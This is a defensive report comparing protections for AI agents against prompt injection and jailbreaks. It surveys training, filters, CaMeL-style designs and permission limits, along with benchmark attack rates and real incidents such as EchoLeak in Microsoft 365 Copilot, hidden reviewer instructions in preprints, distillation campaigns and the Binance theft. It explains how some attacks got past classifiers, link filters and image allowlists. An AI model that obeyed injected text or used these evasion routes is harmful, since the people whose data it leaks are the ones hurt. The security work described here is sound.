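The support-mailbox agent from the mapping example reads mail from strangers, searches old messages and sends new ones. A defence against injection can act in four places: the model's training, filters around the model, the design of the program that runs the model, and the permissions of the agent's tools.

Only the model's developer can train it to rank instructions by source. An agent receives standing instructions from the operator, requests from the user, and text from tools, which anyone may have written. The developer collects conversations in which these sources conflict, such as one where an email tells the agent to forward passwords, and trains the model to obey the highest-ranking source. The model should treat the email only as something to read. This adds no extra step when the agent is working. But the model has learned the ranking from examples,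 so it may not apply it to an email unlike any in its training.

Filters around an agent can also check what its tools return and what it is about to do. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, describes both kinds. In many Anthropic products, probes inspect tool results and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier also blocks tool calls that look dangerous. A company that rents its model can add its own filters without anyone's permission.

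Some designs accept that the model may be fooled and restrict what happens next. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user writes, "Send Maria the delivery date from the supplier's last email":

1. A planning model reads this request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the date and sends it to Maria.
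2. A second model reads the supplier's email and returns a date. It has no access to tools.
3. The software that runs the program labels every value with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the company's rules. One rule might forbid sending text from the mailbox to anyone outside the company.

If the supplier's email also contains an order to mail out all passwords, the agent does not carry it out, because the planning model finished the program before the email was opened. The injection can still change the date that the second model extracts. If the user had asked the agent to pay an invoice, hidden text could have changed the extracted account number. The agent would then have paid the attacker unless a rule required the account to be on the supplier list.

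CaMeL is one of several such designs. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) derive six design patterns from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. Each pattern limits what the agent can do.

| Pattern | How it works | What the support agent gives up |
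|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu and never sees the results | Writing its own answers |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any mail | Choosing the next step from what an email contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Passing on details |
| Dual model | One model plans without seeing the mail, and another reads it without tools | Planning around the content of the mail |
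| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The same, though longer tasks become possible |
| Context minimization | The software deletes text that is no longer needed, such as the customer's question, before the model answers | Referring back to the customer's wording |

Permission limits are a simpler defence. The company lists the tools the agent may call and the values it may pass to them, and can require a person's approval for anything else. Ordinary code enforces the list, just as it enforces the approval rule for new addresses.

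Designs and permissions do little against jailbreaks. If the harm lies in the text the model writes, such as instructions for a weapon, there is no tool call to refuse, so a company mostly depends on training and filters.

### How twelve defences did against adaptive attackers

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked in 2025 all try to stop the model from being fooled or to detect attempts to fool it. None restricts the agent's actions as CaMeL does. Three only change the wording of the prompt, three rely on training, four are filters, and two use a check that is meant to be hidden from the attacker.

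| Defence | How it works | Attack success under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text, so that the model can tell it from instructions | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized instruction against jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against jailbreaks | 100% |
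| StruQ | Training against injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against injections, tested on agents | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter, sold by Google | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the text | Every case tested |
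| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The earlier results were very different. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's ready-made injections. MetaSecAlign's designers reported that 2% got through on the same benchmark, and Data Sentinel's designers reported that it missed almost no attacks.

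The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly used the test from each defence's original paper. The attackers also had advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. When they attacked filters, they saw the filter's confidence score and verdict after every try. They also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take.

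People did well with less information. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition in which more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants 100%. A scenario counted as a success for the participants if any one of them succeeded, so the 100% is not an individual attacker's chance of success.

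*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections with a small number of queries to a language model, tested ten defences. PIGuard blocked all the ready-made injections, but 28.0% of the new ones succeeded. Nasr and colleagues' attack, which took more effort, succeeded 71% of the time against the same filter. The difference suggests that the filter's value depends heavily on how much effort the attacker makes, although the two tests used different set-ups.

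*AutoDojo* also found that some defences still offered protection, especially those that restrict the whole system. Attacks tended to succeed much more often when the user's request was vague. An agent told to "deal with today's mail", unlike one told to send Maria a delivery date, has to look for its instructions in the mail, where an attacker can write. One simple way for a company to act on this finding is to give staff a form for common requests instead of an empty text box.

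Newer training methods may do better than the three in the table. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) trains a model to check whether each instruction it finds is relevant to the user's task, instead of looking for signs of an attack. A simulated attacker supplies the training examples and is rewarded for variety. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against one model and 3.75% against another, and no single attack reached 10%. The models kept most of their usefulness. This is much stronger evidence than a low success rate for ready-made injections. However, the defence's designers chose the attacks, and none of the attacks used the model's internal workings. Several defences in the table also looked strong until outsiders attacked them.

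Permission limits also worked against adaptive attacks in one test. Progent is a research system that checks every tool call against a list of what the current task allows. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent's designers found attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. They simulated a careless user who approves whatever the system proposes, so the result does not depend on anyone reading the approval requests.

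The successful attacks came through the only part of Progent that isn't ordinary code, a language model that can widen the list during a task based on what the tools return. The designers aimed their attacks at this model. A company could remove the weakness by preventing changes to the list once the task starts, but the agent would then have to stop whenever it needed something nobody had foreseen.

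### Which defence stops which risk

Most companies run several defences at once, and a single score for all of them doesn't show which one was effective. To separate their effects, Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, built four small programs that imitate a chatbot service. The first had no defences. The second had a phrase filter that refused any request matching one of eight patterns typical of known jailbreaks. The third had usage limits: a cap on answer length, a single permitted model and a maximum of five requests per second. The fourth had all of these defences, plus a login for the list of tools and a scrubber that removed passwords and personal data.

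A scanner then sent 17 test prompts covering five of OWASP's ten risks. The table shows how many signs of a weakness the scanner found. One prompt can produce several signs because the scanner sends it to several addresses.

| OWASP risk | No defence | Phrase filter | Usage limits | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks (LLM01) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information (LLM02) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
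| Excessive agency (LLM06) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leak of the system prompt (LLM07) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption (LLM10) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The phrase filter stopped jailbreaks and leaks of the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Usage limits stopped unbounded consumption, meaning attempts to run up the operator's bill. Excessive agency disappeared only with the full set of defences, the only set that required a login before showing the tools.

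The other zeros under "usage limits" are misleading because the scanner sent its prompts so quickly that the server began refusing everything, jailbreaks included. An attacker who waited a second between requests would have got through. Maiorano warns that a company that later lifts the rate limit for a large customer may bring back a data leak it thought it had fixed.

He then tested how the defences coped with new wording. He had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash write 300 rewordings of a larger set of 60 prompts, and told it to keep the intent but avoid the original trigger words. The share of jailbreaks that the phrase filter blocked fell from 20% (4 of 20) to 5% (5 of 100). The share of attempts to extract the system prompt that it blocked fell from 25% (2 of 8) to zero (0 of 40).

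The filter that removed every sign of jailbreaking in the 17-prompt test stopped only a fifth of the jailbreaks in the larger set, even before anyone reworded them. A vendor could truthfully report that the filter "covers LLM01" based on the six prompts in the small test.

Rewording the prompts did not make usage limits less effective, because the limits had not blocked any of the originals. In an early run they seemed to stop at least 98% of prompts, but the figure fell to zero for both originals and rewordings once Maiorano slowed the requests to stay under the rate limit. A cap on answer length still limits the bill however a request is worded.

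He also put Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the phrase filter and got the same block rates as with the filter alone. He cautiously concludes that the model's safety training added nothing measurable on these prompts. Even that conclusion may be too strong, because the test counted a prompt as blocked only if the reply contained the filter's fixed refusal phrase or the server returned an error. A refusal in Gemini's own words would have counted as a successful attack.

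The numbers come from imitation chatbots and a few dozen prompts, so they are weak evidence about any real product. But the method is easy to copy. A company can switch on its defences one at a time, slow the test down so that rate limits don't interfere, and reword every prompt before trusting the result.

### Competitions and system cards

Public competitions bring in attackers whom the defence's designers did not choose. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on one that targeted 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Participants, including beginners, made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of these (about 3.3%) got an agent to break its rules, for instance by revealing private data. Nearly all the agents broke their rules for most of the attackers' goals within 10 to 100 tries.

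The security company Gray Swan has since run competitions on indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a large one, and their team includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. Gray Swan also builds a benchmark from competition attacks that worked on many models. The version that Anthropic used in September 2026 has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the stated number of attempts.

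| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without filters designed for prompt injection, so training seems to explain much of their low rates. Those rates are impressive compared with the results of a year earlier. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100.

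But the attacks in the benchmark are fixed, and people wrote them to beat other models. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions had not targeted, because attackers tailor their attacks to the models they target, and those models then do worse. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but someone who spent a week attacking Fable 5.1 itself might exceed the 1.0% success rate. The single-attempt rate is based on only five successes in about 7,100 runs, so chance alone could have halved or doubled it.

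Results also change when the benchmark changes. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% at 15 attempts when it launched. The same model has a rate of 4.8% in the table above, which includes nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. A buyer who compared the older figure for one model with the newer figure for another would be comparing results from two different tests.

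The rate also varies with the kind of task. For Fable 5.1, the rate at 15 attempts was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools directly. A company should look for the figure that matches its agent, because the average of 1.0% would be too low for an agent that clicks through websites.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection test. It also reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on 9 November, so the figures for Fable 5.1 describe the previous version.

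In an August update to the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead gave the share of individual attacks that succeeded, which corresponds to one attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists average success rates for indirect injection of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% for the three versions of the model, Sol, Terra and Luna. Only about 0.05% of attacks that came directly from the user succeeded against Sol. OpenAI used its own attacks and test environments, so the 3.77% cannot be compared with the 0.1% for Fable 5.1.

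The formula for independent tries given earlier does not reliably predict the risk over many attempts from a single-attempt rate. For Opus 4.5, 4.7% per attempt would imply 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The formula overestimates the risk here because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and take many attempts in others, so ten failures are a sign that the eleventh attempt will probably fail too. A company that expects persistent attackers therefore needs a test with as many attempts as those attackers would make, and an attacker with a script can easily make more than 15.

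### What each defence costs

The table sets the four approaches side by side. The success rates come from different tests, so only the large differences mean anything.

| Approach | Attack success | Lost function | Added delay | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training | 96% or more for three older methods; 3% to 4% on average for He and colleagues' | Small in He and colleagues' tests | None | The developer, during training |
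| Filters | 28% to over 90% under adaptive attack | Harmless work that the filter blocks | One extra model run per text, usually on a small model | The deployer, a little per request |
| CaMeL | Injected text cannot add a step, but can change a value | 77% of tasks completed, against 84% without it | Several extra model calls | The deployer, in design work and in nearly three times as many tokens |
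| Permission limits | 0.5% to 4.2% for Progent | Tasks that need an unlisted action | Almost none for a rule; minutes or hours for an approval | The deployer, in staff time |

The figures for CaMeL come from Debenedetti and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo. The loss averages seven percentage points but differs greatly between kinds of task. There is little loss on requests to send known information to a known person. CaMeL's design rules out requests such as "Do whatever the customer asks in this email", because the plan would have to come from the email.

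Filters can disrupt the use of a model more than their small size suggests. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for misuse in areas such as cybersecurity, and when they are triggered, an older model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the classifiers sometimes catch harmless requests and that they are triggered in under 5% of sessions overall. The rate can be much higher in some settings. In the Gray Swan tests of Fable 5.1, the older model took over in about half of the coding runs.

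The programmer and blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, compares Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, although the tasks were not about cybersecurity. Because the two versions have identical weights, the comparison isolates the effect of the safeguards unusually well. However, these safeguards filter for misuse by the user, so a filter for prompt injection would have different false alarms.

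Human approval takes a lot of staff time if the company asks for it too often. If the support agent sends 400 replies a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking them all takes three hours and 20 minutes, and the person will probably stop reading carefully well before the end. If the company checks only replies to addresses that are new to the conversation, and there are eight of those a day, the checks take four minutes. The request also has to show what the agent is about to send and where. An employee can easily refuse "Send two passwords from an email of 3 March to an outside address?" but has almost no information for judging "Allow send_mail?"

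By default, Claude Code now uses a classifier to determine which tool calls to block, instead of asking a person about every risky action. This greatly reduces interruptions, but it replaces a rule or a person with another model that an attacker can try to fool.

### Cheap filters or strict designs

The argument for filters is that they are easy to add and stop many attacks. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and on 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards switched on. The safeguards cut successful attacks by 70% without any change to the model. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tried, yet they still call filters a useful but limited part of a defence because filters block unsophisticated attackers. A blocked attempt also leaves a record that someone can investigate.

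This advantage shrinks when attackers can make repeated attempts. In tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them, according to VentureBeat. The safeguards therefore removed only about 27% of the successes. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the exact drop in the safeguards' effect means little, but some drop is to be expected when an attacker can keep trying.

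Adding more filters helps less than it seems to. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues still got attacks past several filters combined. Anthropic's arrangement has a better chance of stopping attacks because one filter reads incoming text and the other looks at outgoing actions. The second may catch a suspicious payment even if the message that led to it looked harmless.

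Supporters of strict designs reply that an operator should not have to guess how persistent attackers are. CaMeL's planning model never reads the email, so no wording in it can make the model add a step. Nor can any wording override a rule that bars mail to new addresses. No filter or training method in these experiments offers a similar guarantee, and the proofs about filters give no reason to expect a filter that works for every model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

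The strongest objection to this is that trained models now resist attacks very well. The same article reports that browser agents running Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 test scenarios. If attacks almost never work, completing seven fewer tasks in a hundred to stop them seems hard to justify, particularly for an agent that can't do much harm. Strict designs also depend on rules that people write, so a company that forgets the rule about supplier accounts may still pay the wrong account, however carefully it separates its models.

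Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and an attacker can send the same email to many people. At Fable 5.1's rate of roughly 0.1% per attempt, an email sent to 100,000 inboxes handled by agents would hijack about 100 agents on average. The actual number would vary widely between emails, because most would fail against every agent and an occasional one would work on a large share of them.

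How much an operator should give up for a strict design therefore depends mainly on how much harm one successful attack would do. The support agent can reply to the customer who wrote in once a filter has checked the reply for login details, since a mistake there will usually do little harm. But the approval rule for new addresses is worth keeping even if the model has passed every test its developer ran.

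## What has been recorded in deployed systems

The experiments described so far start with someone who has already decided to attack. Records from deployed systems can show who attacks and which methods they choose. These records come from companies' logs, scans of public files and investigations after thefts.

### How phishers get past a detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) is an early field study by a team from universities and companies. One of its case studies uses 100 "evasive" phishing pages, fake login pages that criminals had put online. *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, Robust Intelligence's summary of a talk by two of the team, counts 11 evasion tactics that phishers use.

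A phisher might blur or crop a bank's logo, or write the bank's name in a different typeface. Anyone with an image editor can do this in minutes without knowing anything about the detector. This fits the "realized" label that ATLAS gives to editing an input by hand.

Other researchers have often repeated the claim in the title. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that Apruzzese's team could not identify an attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains why such attackers would be rare in network intrusion detection, where software watches traffic for break-ins. Outsiders cannot see the model's parameters or send it test queries. The measurements it uses also depend on one another, so an attacker can't freely change one without affecting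 others. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits in this field.

That conclusion is reasonable for a detector that outsiders can't query, but less convincing for a marketplace's photo filter, which anyone can test by uploading photos.

The field evidence is also weaker than the title suggests. A finished phishing page doesn't show how its maker designed it, so an investigator could miss a computed change. Even if no page in a random sample of 100 had been made using gradients, the true share could still be as high as about 3%. A collection of known phishing pages also leaves out those that nobody recognized. The study gives deployers a good reason to test hand-made edits first, but it can't show that nobody uses the harder methods.

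In 2023, Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* that adversarial attacks had not become a significant threat to complex real-world systems. They were judging the research of the time, which was mostly on altered inputs. Language models have since given attackers easier methods and more valuable targets.

### Hidden instructions and unsafe model files

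In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 papers posted to a public preprint server by researchers from 14 institutions in eight countries. The researchers had used white or tiny text to tell any language model reading the paper to review it favourably. These were real indirect prompt injections, written by people who stood to gain from the reviews.

The count of 17 is a minimum, because a search for suspicious phrases misses instructions worded differently. It also doesn't show whether any reviewer used a language model on these papers, or whether the model followed the instructions. A conference could test for this by planting a harmless instruction in a few test papers and checking which reviews follow it.

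With scans of model repositories, it is clearer how much was checked. Developers often share models in Python's pickle format, which can run code when someone loads the file, so an attacker can publish a model that installs malware on the computer of anyone who loads it. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face, a public library of models. It had flagged 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, roughly one model for every 27 repositories.

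Most of those flags are probably not attacks. A file can raise one because it contains code that someone could misuse, and honest developers write such code too. A deployer can avoid working out which flags are real by accepting only file formats that store a model's numbers and cannot run code.

### Campaigns to copy commercial models

The largest published figures for attacks on machine learning systems are for model extraction. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

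| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Account details that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
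| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Request metadata, network traces, and timing that matched its public product plans |

The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which an ordinary developer could produce, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop the extraction. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it.

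The signals that exposed the campaigns appeared only when Anthropic compared accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests with the same timing. Another signal was repetition. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt is harmless, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times.

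To copy a language model's skill at a particular kind of task, an attacker needs varied questions, just as copying an image classifier takes varied photographs. But the attacker can put all the questions into the same template, so a monitor could compare the structure of prompts and ignore their subject.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Defenders who update their rules monthly would be too slow to keep up with such an opponent.

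Anthropic responded with classifiers to detect extraction traffic and tools to find coordinated accounts. It also shared technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers, and tightened checks on the educational, security-research and startup accounts that the campaigns had exploited most often. It is developing ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Anthropic gives no figures for how well these measures work or how many honest customers the classifiers flag.

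The same month, Google reported a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning. Google said it recognized the attack in real time.

Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in this story. It uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported, and it alone holds the logs behind the figures. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Distillation is also a normal way to make a cheaper model, and coverage in Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's strongest complaint is about the false accounts and the breach of its terms, because neither depends on how the laboratories used the answers.

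Such a campaign can also involve companies that rent a model. If a company's product passes customers' prompts to the model largely unchanged, someone trying to copy the model can query it through the product. The company would see a group of new customers sending similar prompts, and a higher bill.

### A face check at a Chinese tax office

Accounts of single attacks can show where a defender could have intervened, which aggregate figures rarely do. MITRE's case study *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* describes a fraud that began in 2018, in which two people in China got past the facial recognition check of a local government tax system and collected $77 million with false invoices.

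| Step | Matching technique | Log that could have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy face photographs and identity details on the black market | ATT&CK T1589 Gather Victim Identity Information | None at the tax office |
| Turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes | AML.T0016.001 Software Tools | None |
| Prepare cheap phones that send a stored video in place of the camera's picture | AML.T0008.001 Consumer Hardware | Device details, once the phone connects |
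| Register accounts in the victims' names | AML.T0021 Establish Accounts | Registration records |
| Play the video to the face check | AML.T0015 Evade AI Model | Stored video and match scores |
| Send invoices from a shell company | AML.T0048.000 Financial Harm | Invoices and payments |

The classifier compared faces, and the face in the video belonged to the person whose account the attackers were opening. Adversarial training would not have helped, because nobody had altered the face to resemble someone else's. The weakness was the assumption that the video came from a camera filming a living person.

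The tax office could not have stopped the first two steps. Its earliest possible defense was to accept pictures only from phones verified to be running unmodified software. This would have blocked the phones used in the attack, although some honest people with old or unusual phones would have had to visit an office. A limit on how much a newly registered company could invoice would have taken effect later in the attack, but it would have worked however the attackers passed the face check.

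### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of a security company, disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and documents. The flaw, which the team called EchoLeak, let an outsider steal internal data by sending one email, and the recipient did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

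| Step | Matching technique | Log that could have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider sends an email with instructions worded as if for the human recipient | AML.T0066 Retrieval Content Crafting | Incoming mail |
| The employee asks Copilot about something else, and Copilot retrieves the email | AML.T0051.001 Indirect | Copilot's record of what it retrieved |
| The model copies internal data into the web address of an image | AML.T0085 Data from AI Services | The full answer, including its links |
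| The employee's browser loads the image from that address and so sends the data out | AML.T0077 LLM Response Rendering | Web traffic, where the request seems to go to Microsoft |

Microsoft had several defences in place, and the researchers got past all of them. A classifier meant to detect prompt injections missed an email that never mentioned an AI. A link filter did not recognize one way of writing a link. The browser could load images only from approved addresses, but one of the approved Microsoft services would forward the request to an outsider.

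Keeping mail from outside senders out of Copilot's searches would have stopped the attack earliest, but it would be a serious loss for a sales team, which could no longer ask Copilot what a customer wrote. A company could limit the exclusion to staff who handle the most sensitive documents. Stopping answers from loading images automatically was a less disruptive option for Microsoft, at the last step of the attack. The model would still have followed the injected instructions, but the data would have stayed inside the company unless the employee clicked.

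As with the support mailbox, an investigator would need the assistant's own records to reconstruct the attack. A log of only the employee's question and the visible part of the answer leaves out the malicious email and the image address.

### The hijacked AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean group and that North Korea denied it. Muncaster (2026) gives the fullest timeline in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, drawing on the account Binance published on 3 November.

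| Date | Step | Matching technique | Log that could have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Engineer A clicks on a malicious advertisement and installs a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software | ATT&CK T1204 User Execution | Installed software (Binance did detect this) |
| September | Engineer B downloads a coding "assignment" from a fake employer onto a work computer | ATT&CK T1566.003 Spearphishing via Service | Downloads and newly started programs |
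| September | The assignment's code replaces part of a development tool and contacts the attackers' server | ATT&CK T1554 Compromise Host Software Binary | Changed program files, outgoing connections |
| 20 October | The attackers use an internal AI tool from B's computer to take over the computers of engineers A and C | Possibly AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | The AI tool's record of users, requests and actions |
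| After 20 October | They find a token on A's computer that allows them to deploy software | ATT&CK T1552 Unsecured Credentials | Access to stored credentials |
| 29 October, 17:15 to 19:56 | They log on to C's computer, deploy a container (a packaged program) with A's credentials and start a malicious script | ATT&CK T1610 Deploy Container | Deployment records |
| 29 October, 20:05 to 20:09 | Binance's wallets send cryptocurrency to the attackers | ATT&CK T1657 Financial Theft | Wallet transactions |

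Only one of the seven steps involves an AI system, and its entry is tentative because the published account says that the attackers used the tool to compromise two computers but does not explain how. They may have asked an agent to run commands, injected instructions into something it read, or used the connections the tool already had. Each would be a different attack with different remedies. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) rightly cautions that Binance's account does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own.

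Some coverage overstated AI's role in the Binance hack. In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*, Landymore (2026) blames vibe coding, the practice of letting an AI write software from loose instructions. The engineer did want an AI coding tool in June, but ordinary malware infected the computer. Binance noticed it, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what the engineer and his colleagues did.

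Blocking the June download might not have prevented the theft, because the attackers could see from Engineer B's profile on a recruitment site that he worked at Binance. Stopping work computers from running unapproved code, or confining such code to an isolated machine with no route to internal tools, is the earliest measure that would have broken the known chain of events. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, whom Muncaster quotes, also recommends controls on what employees can download and run, but says developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of work.

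The next chance to stop the theft was at the AI tool. An engineer's assistant doesn't normally need to change other engineers' computers, so a permission limit could have blocked the request without any need to determine whether it was malicious. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. An alarm on the tool's activity would also have been valuable, because the thieves waited nine days after taking over the two computers, leaving time to respond.

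In the last step, the wallets sent out 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, too fast for a human analyst to respond to an alarm. Only an automatic rule could have acted in time, such as a cap on hourly withdrawals or a delay on very large transfers to new addresses. Such a rule occasionally delays a legitimate customer, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with the loss.

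Nairametrics (2025) reported that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, had warned of this method in September 2025, a year before Engineer B opened his assignment. Zhao described fake interviews in which North Korean hackers send malicious "sample code" to exchange employees. A company can publicize a technique without having a control that stops it.

### MITRE's rapid report on OpenClaw

MITRE has tried to shorten the time between an incident and usable advice. Cunningham and Dotter describe the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report as a new, faster model for analysing emerging incidents and attackers' methods. The report covers OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026. People run it on their own computers, control it through chat apps and extend it with "skills" that strangers publish.

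MITRE worked mainly from attacks that security researchers had demonstrated. Some owners had left the agent's control panel open to the internet, so anyone could read stored passwords and give the agent commands. A malicious skill could run code on the computer of anyone who installed it. One flaw let an attacker take over the agent when its owner clicked a link. Instructions hidden in a web page could also let an attacker control the agent remotely.

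The ATLAS mitigations that fit these attacks limit what a manipulated agent can do, as in the support-mailbox example. This would mean running OpenClaw on a separate machine or account without the owner's main passwords, blocking access to its control panel from the internet, and installing only reviewed skills.

These measures are easy for a company to adopt, but they remove much of what attracts private users, who want the agent to have access to everything. The case also shows why speed matters, because an agent can go from unknown to widely installed within weeks. However, MITRE's account lists possible attacks and does not establish how many OpenClaw users lost anything.

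### What incident databases count

The best-known public database of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers and researchers submit reports. In March 2026, a tracker counted 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents there, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

Most of these entries are not attacks, because the database covers any harm that involves an AI system. Krawczyk and colleagues mention a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that set off a market crash and a face-recognition match that contributed to a wrongful arrest. A search for attacks would need to use the field for the attacker's intent, but that field is optional and contributors fill it in inconsistently.

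The AI Vulnerability Database is closer to what a security team needs but much smaller. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its public site. The report they reproduce as an example describes a real fault that involved no attack, in which a model rated the same neutral sentence differently depending on the country it named.

The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, mixes categories in another way. Three of its entries about cryptocurrency illustrate this:

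- OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) concerns a flaw in the software of a bitcoin wallet. The maker had used AI to review the code, and the AI missed the flaw.
- OECD's *AI Deepfake Zoom Scams Target Crypto Community, Leading to Account Thefts* (2025) concerns criminals who used AI to impersonate people on video calls.
- OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) concerns AI that worked as intended.

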